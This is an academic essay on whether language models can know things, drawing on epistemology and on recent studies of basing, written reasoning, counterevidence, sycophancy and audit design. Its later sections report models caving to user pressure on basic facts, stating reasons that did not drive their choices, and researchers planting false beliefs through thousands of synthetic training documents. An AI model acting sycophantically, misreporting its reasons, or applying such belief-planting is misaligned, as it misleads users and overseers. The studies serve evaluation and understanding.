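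Mattey thinks this ends the dispute, because externalists are explaining one kind of knowledge and Lehrer another, and there is no "unqualified" knowledge left to argue about. Hilary Kornblith denies that the second grade is better. He argues that the point of reflecting on beliefs is supposed to be to make them more reliable, and that reflection often doesn't do so. In *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, Carter and McKenna argue that Sosa can answer all of Kornblith's criticisms.

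An example Sosa gives in *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, suggests one answer. The huntress Diana takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. Even if great skill carries the arrow to its target, she chose a bad shot. Reflection can therefore help her choose when to shoot, even if it doesn't improve her aim. For a language model, the equivalent competence is choosing when to answer. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues that penalised mistakes heavily, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question, so they lacked this competence, at least on those questions.

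The distinction helps an auditor only if the certificate specifies which grade of knowledge it covers. Good recall may be enough for a tourist's chatbot, but a medical assistant that has to decide when to consult a doctor also needs some reflective competence.

### Having a reason and using it

Having a good reason for a belief does not justify it if the believer ignores that reason. Philosophers use the term *basing relation* for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Ingrid had excellent evidence of danger, but she ignored it and based her belief on a black cat.

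Lehrer challenged the usual view that a reason can give someone knowledge only if it helps to cause the belief. He imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders and clearly committed seven. The lawyer reads cards and concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth, then finds a complicated argument that proves it. But the lawyer wants so much to believe that the killer of all eight has been found that only faith in the cards sustains the belief that the client is innocent of the eighth. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman finds this unconvincing because he thinks the lawyer doesn't know the client is innocent of the eighth murder if the lawyer believes it solely because of the cards.

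Goldman seems right about the lawyer, but the reason for a belief doesn't have to be what first produced it. In another of Lehrer's cases, Raco, a racist doctor, first believes out of prejudice that members of a certain race are susceptible to a disease. He later finds good medical evidence that they are. If that evidence now sustains his belief, he can have knowledge even though the belief began as prejudice. Similarly, a delivery chatbot might first guess "Tuesday" and then look up the tracking record. Whether it then knows the delivery day depends on whether it would change its answer if the record changed.

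Kevin McCain (2012) explains basing in terms of interventions. Very roughly, a belief is based on a reason if changing the reason, while holding other causes fixed, would change the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a related account, on which the believer must be disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Evaluators can apply this idea to a model by changing its inputs and asking the same question again, which is much harder to do with a person.

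Two complications affect such tests. First, a cause isn't always a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped to cause the belief but is no evidence for it. Second, a belief may have more support than it needs. A table with four legs at the corners and one in the middle stays up when the middle leg is removed, although that leg was helping to hold it up.

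### The training record

When a model answers from memory, the most natural justification for its answer is the text it learned from. An internalist can't easily accept this justification because the model no longer has access to that text, but an externalist can treat the text like the forgotten source of a person's belief.

Finding a reliable page in the training text that gives the right answer does not show that the model learned the answer there, because it may have learned it elsewhere or guessed it from a pattern. The direct test would be to retrain the model without that page and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every fact in a large model would take far too much computation, although researchers can run such experiments on small ones. The test can also fail when many pages give the same fact. If thousands of pages place Kirstenbosch in Cape Town, removing any one of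 them will not change the answer, so the tester would have to remove them all.

Even after a successful test, the quality of the sources still needs checking. The answer about Harrow Creek does rest on the pages that give its date, but those pages all copied the same typing error.

### Documents in the prompt

Reliance on a document is easier to test. If a delivery chatbot has a tracking record in its prompt, the tester can change "Tuesday" to "Friday" in the record. If the chatbot still answers "Tuesday", its original answer probably wasn't based on the record. If it switches to "Friday", the record at least influences its answer.

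A tester can also try to tell from a model's activations where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three small models with public weights. They took Wikipedia passages and checked which names each model could supply without seeing the passage. They removed the names a model could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them from the passage. They then trained probes to tell the two cases apart.

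The best probes scored about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Programs given only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the two sets differed somewhat in wording, but not enough to explain the probes' success. A simpler probe was at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions without further training.

Brink and colleagues checked in several ways whether the probe was detecting an answer's source or only something correlated with it. When they paired questions a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage. When a model could have used either source, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as read from the passage, so it wasn't just detecting whether the model had memorised the fact.

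The hardest check used passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context, as if a question about the capital of Mongolia came with an article about a wrestler from Ulaanbaatar. The probe's score dropped to 0.72, and a more complex version did little better than chance. The matching name may have caused the probes to err. Or the models may have in fact taken the name from the passage, as in Sylvia's case, where something causes an answer without supporting it. A tester can distinguish a document that supports an answer from one that merely prompts it by keeping the name in the document but changing the claims about it.

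The source of an answer affects how often it is right. Errors rose by up to about 70% when models needed their memory but relied on a misleading passage, and by about 30% when they needed the passage but relied on memory. Brink and colleagues mention that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days, although the airline had no such rule. A signal that the answer hadn't come from the airline's policy could have prompted someone to check it. But the models also made many errors while using the right source, since a model can misread a document or remember something false.

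### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text appears to meet the internalist's requirement that a believer be able to state its reasons. A tester has to check both whether the text affects the answer and whether it accurately describes what led the model to that answer.

To test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer, a tester can change the step and let the model continue from there. Suppose a model adds three prices correctly and answers "£47". If the tester changes one of the prices in its working and the answer is still "£47", that step played no part. But written reasoning does help in some cases. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled reversed facts much better when it reasoned first.

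The second is harder to check, because it requires independent evidence of why the model gave its answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* obtained such evidence by studying many choices. Models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high. The researchers used the choices to fit a formula for the probability *p* that a model picks option A:

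log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute *k*, and *b*ₖ is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. Suppose the weight is 2 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 2 and safety contributes 3. If the model chooses A, safety is the *inferred driver* of that choice, even though the model generally gives efficacy more weight.

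The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the one inferred to have driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. They occurred in 42% of cases in the quarter where the two contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute most clearly drove the choice.

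The formula might be wrong about what drove a choice, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing information. In 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named, they removed the information about one or the other. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The named attribute was therefore often a real influence, but usually not the strongest.

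These were small or medium-sized models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, making artificial choices. They named the attribute after choosing, so the result applies to their reports of reasons, not to the reasoning before an answer. Letting the models reason first improved the match on all three subjects for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B, but the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B did worse than the ordinary one. The paper cites earlier studies, including one of reasoning models by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), as evidence that written reasoning can be only loosely connected to what drove a choice.

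A correct action can also come with a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly adjust how a program was compiled (translated into instructions for the chip) and explain why each change should make the program faster. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one change, the model predicted fewer cache misses (delays in fetching data from memory). The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. When the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier, the explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but the changes helped only 60% of the time. The success rates may not be stable, since a follow-up experiment on compiling found average rates of 33% at best.

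Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions weren't based on its explanations, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The model may have chosen the change because it expected fewer cache misses, in which case it acted on its stated reason and the reason was false. Similarly, a doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis, and the treatment can still fail. To test whether the model acts on its explanations, an experimenter would have to change its hypothesis and see whether it chose a different action.

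### A proof that anyone can check

A mathematical proof avoids much of this difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving up to three variables. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. The hypothesis was that any method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a proof that the computer program Lean had checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

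Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. So a mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is false doesn't need to know how the AI discovered the proof, whether its written reasoning was honest or how often it is right about mathematics. The proof would be just as good if the AI had found the idea by a lucky guess. Norman, by contrast, has no grounds for his belief about the President that anyone could inspect.

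A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the negation of the hypothesis, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. Lean could also have a fault. Someone who runs Lean without following the proof relies on a reliable process, much as an externalist would allow, but unlike Truetemp they have good reasons to trust it.

A valid proof shows that people can know the result, but not that the model knows it. To test whether the model's answer depends on the proof, a tester could introduce an error that makes Lean reject the proof, then ask the model whether the hypothesis is false. If the model has no other source and remains just as sure, its answer didn't depend on Lean's check. A model answering from memory, without the proof, can know the result only by relying on a source, like most people who have heard the news.

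Few answers can be justified this way. There is no formal proof that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town, and the best way to check is to consult a map or visit the garden.

### Can a tool turn a guess into a reason?

Sending a proof to Lean means passing a model's own output through a tool. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* argues that passing output through a tool often adds no support. In its example, an agent running on one language model consults a "risk expert" tool, which sends the question to another language model. The second model replies that the risk is high, and the agent's software records this reply as an observation, with the same standing as a reading from a sensor or a database.

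The paper holds that a step adds support only if it brings in new observations or new rules whose correctness has been established externally, such as mathematical derivations and verified algorithms. A sensor provides observations and Lean applies established rules, so both can add support. The "risk expert" does neither, and according to the paper, using a better model as the expert wouldn't help because its reply would still be generated text.

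This is right when both models would make the same mistakes, but too strong as a general rule. Suppose each model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If the second always repeats the first, their agreement adds nothing, and the answer is still 80% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer on which they agree is right

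0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

of the time. People gain support in the same way from a second doctor who hasn't seen the first one's diagnosis. Language models learn from much of the same text, however, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An auditor should measure how often they make the same mistakes before counting one model's agreement as support for another.

Even a tool that works perfectly supports only the part of the answer it checks. If a model invents a monthly price of £14 and uses a calculator to work out the yearly cost, £168 is the correct product, but there is no reason to think the customer will pay it. Similarly, a web search can confirm that a page gives the monthly price as £14, but the price may still be a guess if another copy of the model wrote that page.

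## Must a knower respond to counterevidence?

A chatbot can have a good reason for an answer and still handle objections to it badly. The delivery chatbot should change its answer when the carrier posts a delay, but not when a customer merely complains. It is less clear whether a system must respond this way to *know* the delivery day. Some philosophers approach this question by asking what the believer would think if the facts were different, and others by asking what happens to knowledge when counterevidence arrives.

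### Following the facts

Robert Nozick's tracking condition belongs to a definition with four parts. On his account, S knows p by a method M if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes p by using M,
3. if p were false and S used M to decide whether p, S would not believe p, and
4. if p were true in slightly different circumstances and S used M, S would still believe p.

The third part, the tracking condition, mentions the method because of cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is healthy. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was healthy, but not from looking at him.

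The fourth part excludes people who are right but could easily have lost their belief. Suppose a dictator dies and the newspapers report it, but then every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies the story. One man misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. Nozick was reluctant to say that this man knows it, since the man would have stopped believing it if he had turned on the radio. A chatbot that would abandon a correct answer as soon as a user doubted it is in much the same position, even if no user has done so yet.

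The tracking condition seems to exclude too much. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. The person would still believe this if the bag had snagged, yet the belief looks like knowledge. Similarly, a chatbot without a search tool would give the same name for a town's mayor even if the mayor had resigned this morning. So would most residents, and on an ordinary day they presumably know who their mayor is.

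Arithmetic raises the opposite problem. Seven plus five could not have been anything but 12, so the tracking condition never applies to it. A program that prints "12" in reply to every sum also meets the fourth part of Nozick's definition for seven plus five, so it seems to count as knowing the answer under that definition, assuming it has beliefs at all.

Jonathan Vogel added that on Nozick's view nobody knows that a particular belief of theirs isn't mistaken, because someone who is wrong about the mayor also believes that they are not wrong. Many philosophers prefer a safety condition because of such cases and because Nozick's view conflicts with closure. The belief about the rubbish bag is safe as long as bags rarely snag.

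### Evidence that takes knowledge away

A defeater is evidence that takes away a belief's justification. Suppose someone checks a tracking page and comes to believe that a package will arrive on Tuesday. A delay notice would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence that the belief is false. News that the tracking page has frozen would be an *undercutting* defeater, because it casts doubt on how the person formed the belief, although it gives no reason to expect the package on any other day.

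On the usual view, a strong defeater destroys knowledge even if it is misleading. Suppose the chatbot knows that the package will arrive on Tuesday, and the carrier then posts a delay notice by mistake. If the chatbot changes its answer, it no longer believes the truth, and if it keeps its answer, its belief is no longer justified. Either way, it no longer knows the delivery day, even though the package will still arrive on Tuesday. A message admitting the mistake would restore the knowledge.

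Evidence that a believer has never encountered usually doesn't destroy their knowledge. Many web pages deny the Moon landings, and if unread pages could destroy knowledge, hardly anyone would know that the landings happened. The man who missed the denials of the dictator's death is a harder case, perhaps because everyone around him has heard them.

The usual view therefore doesn't require a knower to respond well to counterevidence it never encounters. Granite, the invented chatbot that almost never changes an answer, can know where Kirstenbosch is because no serious evidence places the garden elsewhere. Its stubbornness may still count against it for another reason. If Granite would give the same answer whatever its sources contained, its answer isn't based on them.

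### The dogmatism puzzle

In 1973 Gilbert Harman published a puzzle that he credited to Saul Kripke. It seems to show that anyone who knows something may ignore all evidence against it:

1. The chatbot knows that the package will arrive on Tuesday.
2. If the package will arrive on Tuesday, any evidence that it won't is misleading.
3. So the chatbot knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. It is right to disregard evidence that one knows to be misleading.
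5. So the chatbot may disregard a delay notice.

Harman replied that the notice is a defeater, so once the chatbot has read it, the chatbot no longer knows that the package will arrive on Tuesday. It therefore also no longer knows that the notice is misleading, which it would need to know to dismiss the notice.

This reply doesn't explain what is wrong with refusing to look at evidence. A developer who knows that the Earth is round could train a model never to revise that answer, and no defeater would have any effect. The policy seems harmless for that one fact, but it would be a bad general policy because the developer can't pick out all the model's true answers in advance, and training it to protect whatever it believes would also protect its mistakes.

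Maria Lasonen-Aarnio challenged the usual view in 2010. Suppose a woman can see that a wall is red, and a trustworthy friend wrongly tells her that red lamps are shining on it. The friend's remark changes neither her eyesight nor the lighting, so if knowledge depends on things like reliability or safety, it is hard to see how the remark could remove it. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the woman can still know that the wall is red if she goes on believing it, but that it is unreasonable of her to do so, because warnings from trustworthy friends are usually right and people who ignore them will mostly keep false beliefs.

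Goldman avoids this result by requiring that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led her to give the belief up. Lasonen-Aarnio instead separates knowing from being reasonable, so she can't use Harman's reply to the puzzle. She has to say that the woman may know the warning is misleading and still be wrong to disregard it. For an evaluator, the two views differ less than they seem to, because ignoring the mistaken delay notice is a bad response on both. They differ only on whether the chatbot still knew the delivery day.

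### Should an agent obey its own doubts?

Heeding warnings only when they are accurate is a better policy than always heeding them or always ignoring them. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally follow this policy, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they haven't noticed. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent might be able to follow it.

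In Agolli's example, an agent concludes from sound reasoning that a piece of software has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns, without finding any particular mistake, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while judging the belief unjustified. An obvious remedy is a veto that makes the agent drop any conclusion it judges unjustified.

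Agolli tests the veto on 1,000 invented cases in which the evaluator has issued a warning. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1 point, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. The agent has an internal signal, such as a confidence level, that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. The self-assessment can't use this signal but has a separate check.

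| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep those with the signal, subject to the veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but its veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that have the signal but fail the self-assessment, and 57 of those are sound. Agolli therefore recommends that the agent check disputed conclusions rather than withdraw them automatically. Checking is worthwhile because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 that pass both tests.

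The result depends on the scoring. If the agent loses 1.3 points for an unsound conclusion instead of 1, it does slightly better with the veto. An agent that recommends drug doses should probably act on its doubts, at least until someone has checked. It is also uncertain whether any current model fits the example. Agolli cites research in which a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own assessment did, scoring 0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. But that research concerned wrong answers, not unsound reasoning, and nobody has tested whether such a signal guides a model after a credible warning.

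### How far an answer should move

A system can give way to pressure that carries no evidence, or it can hold out against good evidence. Bayes' theorem provides a standard for detecting both faults. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in a claim and then receives evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true. Its new credence should be

0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) ≈ 0.66.

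The model should still treat the claim as more likely true than false, but its credence is now too low for outright belief. Suppose instead that a user simply insists that the claim is false, and that users do this equally often whether a claim is true or false. The user's insistence is then no evidence against the claim, and the model's credence should stay at 0.95.

A user's opinion is often some evidence. If users are right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, one objection should lower a model's credence in its answer from 0.95 to about 0.89. Repeating the objection should not lower it further. A model that counted every repetition as new evidence would fall to 0.60 after three objections and 0.39 after four, and would then change its answer.

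Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this ideal. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed it the answer and accuracy rate of an invented adviser, described as another model. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

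Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would change an ideal reasoner's. On a two-option question, advice that is right 50% of the time is uninformative, but Gemma usually switched its answer after such advice if its confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma usually switched below 96% confidence, while an ideal reasoner would switch only below 70%. When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after contrary advice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The same model could thus respond too much or too little to contrary advice, depending on whether its earlier answer was in the prompt. They found both tendencies in GPT-4o as well.

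Evidence can also be irrelevant to the question, or support the right answer for a bad reason. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o several kinds of passage along with each question. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and its accuracy on 200 science questions.

| Passage supplied | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
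| Good evidence for the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Evidence that conflicts with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| The right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Evidence about a different question should not affect confidence, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence slightly more than conflicting evidence did. The last row includes passages that reach the answer by a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o often adopted these answers, although its confidence fell a little. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models lack justified belief by Bayesian standards. That verdict is harsh without a human comparison, since people are poor Bayesians too. Both models are also now old.

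### Giving way to users

*Sycophancy* is a model's excessive readiness to agree with its user. Researchers usually trace it to post-training, because human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophancy is largely a side effect of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information in the prompt.

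One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. They followed it about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user, though training on approval could have left a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on who sees the answer.

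In another test, half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus 5 would score better on a test of sycophancy alone. But when the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A responsive model should treat evidence very differently from bare assertion, and Opus 5's two rates differ by only six percentage points, so its low rate for users partly reflects a general reluctance to change its answers.

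Instructions not to defer to users had a similar drawback, as they also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues then found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy in two small open-weight models, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also learned less from credible sources.

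The two faults may still be separable. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model pick out which words in its prompt are user pressure and which are relevant information. Their software then weakens the influence of the pressure and strengthens that of the information. In a test where the user and a passage supported different answers, a model followed the passage 58.2% of the time with this method, up from 44.0%, and followed the user 5.5% of the time, down from 22.5%.

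However, He and colleagues designed these passages to conflict with the correct answer, and they count a model as stubborn if it keeps that answer. On the usual view of defeat, even a false passage may well require a change of mind if it is convincing enough. But a model that has learned from thousands of pages that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town needn't abandon that answer just because one paragraph places the garden in Durban.

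*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. It measures how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one when asked "Are you sure?" and given a wrong suggestion, and how often it changes a wrong answer to a right one when given genuine evidence. It also presents the same evidence as the user's own claim, because good evidence should count no matter who supplies it.

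Measured sycophancy varies greatly with the form of the challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the bare question "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, and another in which results differed substantially depending on whether the user's view was phrased as a question or an assertion. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, stating a wrong answer succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 45% for appeals to authority and 40% for social pressure. One would expect the reverse if the models were weighing evidence, and the result fits poorly with the finding that credible sources have the most influence. Sycophancy also varies by model. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far a model defers to its user, gives Grok-4-1-fast a score of +84, GPT-5.6 Terra +26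 and Claude Fable 5 +19.

### Five basic facts under pressure

Most of these tests use exam questions, on which a model might reasonably be uncertain. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of facts that almost nobody doubts: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

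The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised the way it argued, but they offered no evidence against the facts. Every model eventually gave way. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. After a user asked GPT-4o to trust the user's judgment over its own, it replied that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

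Some of the February models resisted these appeals but gave way to a longer sceptical argument. They agreed that they couldn't check their own reasoning without relying on it, and then that they therefore had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would more often keep the belief while admitting they couldn't answer the argument, but they didn't test any people. Their result fits Kim and Thorne's earlier finding that models did not protect core knowledge in revision tasks.

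The study shows that models can give way on basic facts, but not that they usually do. It ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it rejected the fact or suspended judgment in at least one run. A model that became agnostic about the Earth's shape in one run was therefore counted the same as a model that called the Earth flat in all five.

A model that gives way may still have known the fact beforehand. A clever sceptic can persuade a student to suspend judgment about whether she has hands, but she knew she had them before the conversation and presumably knows it again soon afterwards. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, and in a new one it will again answer that the Earth is round. Someone who accepts the fourth part of Nozick's definition could reply that a model that gives way so easily never knew the fact. But that reply depends on which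 circumstances count as only "slightly different", and it is unusual for a user to spend twenty turns disputing a model's arithmetic.

### Beliefs that researchers planted

Resisting pressure doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model can defend a falsehood just as firmly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false beliefs and tested how deep those beliefs went. To convince Llama 3.3 70B that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had an AI write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They then trained the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They planted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, and compared the method with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

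Their measure of *belief depth* has three parts:

- *Generality:* whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness:* whether it keeps the claim after a warning that its training included something false, or in a four-turn debate with another model.
- *Internal representation:* whether probes that detect true statements classify the claim as true.

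The claims planted through documents mostly passed all three tests. One model was taught that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 by 52% to 48%, when 59% had voted to keep them. It defended the false result in debate by citing turnout in rural counties. The planted beliefs also appeared when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although the documents were in English. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning hardly weakened them. By contrast, models that had only read a claim in the prompt often abandoned it under pressure, and editing the weights directly rarely affected related tasks.

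The method was less successful with obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Models used that claim to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A stricter probe, trained to find planted falsehoods, also detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

A plausible falsehood can therefore be stable, well connected to other beliefs and resistant to pressure, and even resemble a truth inside the model. The tests are good evidence of belief, but they don't show whether the belief is true. Stubbornness in debate is poor evidence of good judgment, since the Kansas model defended its error much as a well-informed model would defend the truth.

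Slocum and colleagues also tested how the models handled counterevidence. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, accurate account, belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But when the search returned the false account to an ordinary model, that model often accepted it. The models seemed to follow authoritative text whether it was true or false, which weakens the case that the drop in belief showed responsiveness to evidence.

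The models were even less critical during training. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. This notice was a very clear undercutting defeater, and the models recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Yet it weakened belief only in the most obvious falsehoods. Training prevented belief in all the false claims only when it used conversations in which the model had instructions to *pretend* that the claim was true.

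These findings help show when a model's answers meet the tracking condition. The written record has to follow the facts, and the model has to follow the record. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that models follow the record closely unless a planted claim contradicts too much else they have learned. Whether the record follows the facts depends on the people who write it. Guidebooks are usually right about where a garden is, but in the country whose newspapers deny the dictator's death, a model trained on those newspapers would answer that he is alive. A search tool would correct that answer only if the tool reached sources the government doesn't control.

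## How an audit should certify that a system knows something

An audit is an independent check that ends in a signed statement. Most people who rely on the statement can't repeat the check, so the statement's wording matters as much as the tests. An auditor has to decide what to test, how many failures to accept and what the statement should say, but doesn't have to settle which theory of knowledge is right.

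Pharmacy staff ask a hypothetical chatbot called Heron whether a customer can safely take two medicines together. Heron looks both up in a formulary (a reference work on medicines) before it answers. All the figures about Heron are invented.

### Write the sentence to be certified

The auditor needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "Heron 2.1, with the prompt and formulary of 1 November 2026, knows whether common medicines are safe to take together, for use by trained pharmacy staff who check its sources, until 31 March 2027." "Heron knows medicine" is too vague to test.

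Changing any part of that sentence could change the result. Without the formulary, for example, Heron would have to answer from its weights. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify what an evaluator tested, including the system's name and version, whether anyone has fine-tuned it, how the evaluator accessed it, the temperature, the tools and any limit on tokens or queries.

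An auditor should settle the audit's intended use before choosing questions. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing in which designers first decide what they are evaluating, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them, then describe, justify and support each later choice. When Liu and colleagues applied this method to three well-known benchmarks, they found that many design choices had no stated justification. An auditor who starts from a convenient public exam also risks leaving choices unjustified, and may certify knowledge that the audit's users don't need.

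A certificate that a system knows something also needs to define "knows". Jo and Wilson argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that a score supports a conclusion about ability only when combined with a theory of what ability is. Suppose a model gets 480 of 500 four-option questions right. If ability is the average score, the model's ability is 96%. If we instead assume that the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 473 answers (94.7%) and guessed about 7 of the other 27 correctly. Other theories account for the difficulty of each question, or allow for slips by someone who has the necessary skills. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is always best. They ask evaluators to state which theory they use, and provide an "Evaluation Card" for recording it.

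Heron's auditor uses a strict definition, under which Heron knows an answer if the answer is right, stays the same across ordinary wordings of the question, is supported by the formulary entry Heron cites, changes in response to good evidence against it, and doesn't change when someone pushes back without evidence. The auditor also publishes the accuracy score separately, so a reliabilist can use that figure alone. Someone who thinks language models know nothing can read "knows" as shorthand for passing these tests.

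### Choose the conditions by use

The same test results can justify one use of a system and rule out another.

| Use | What matters most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | Accuracy and sources the user can check | Confidence figures, resistance to pressure |
| Advising people | Accuracy, stability across wordings, informative confidence, good responses to challenges | Consistency on contrived logic questions |
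| Acting unsupervised | A very low failure rate, attention to new evidence, stopping when unsure | Explanations written for users |
| Holding hazardous knowledge | Whether any realistic prompt produces a right answer | Stability, calibration, reasons |

An occasional wrong answer about a garden's opening hours wastes about a minute, because the user can click on the source. Someone who asks for medical advice usually can't check it, and may reword the question or argue with the answer. A system that gives advice therefore needs to stay consistent when a question is reworded, admit when it doesn't know and respond well to challenges.

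When a system acts unsupervised, nobody checks its answers before it acts on them. An agent that makes 10,000 bookings a month and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 wrong bookings a month. Calibration matters because the agent has to decide when to stop and ask a person, and responsiveness to counterevidence matters because the facts can change during a task.

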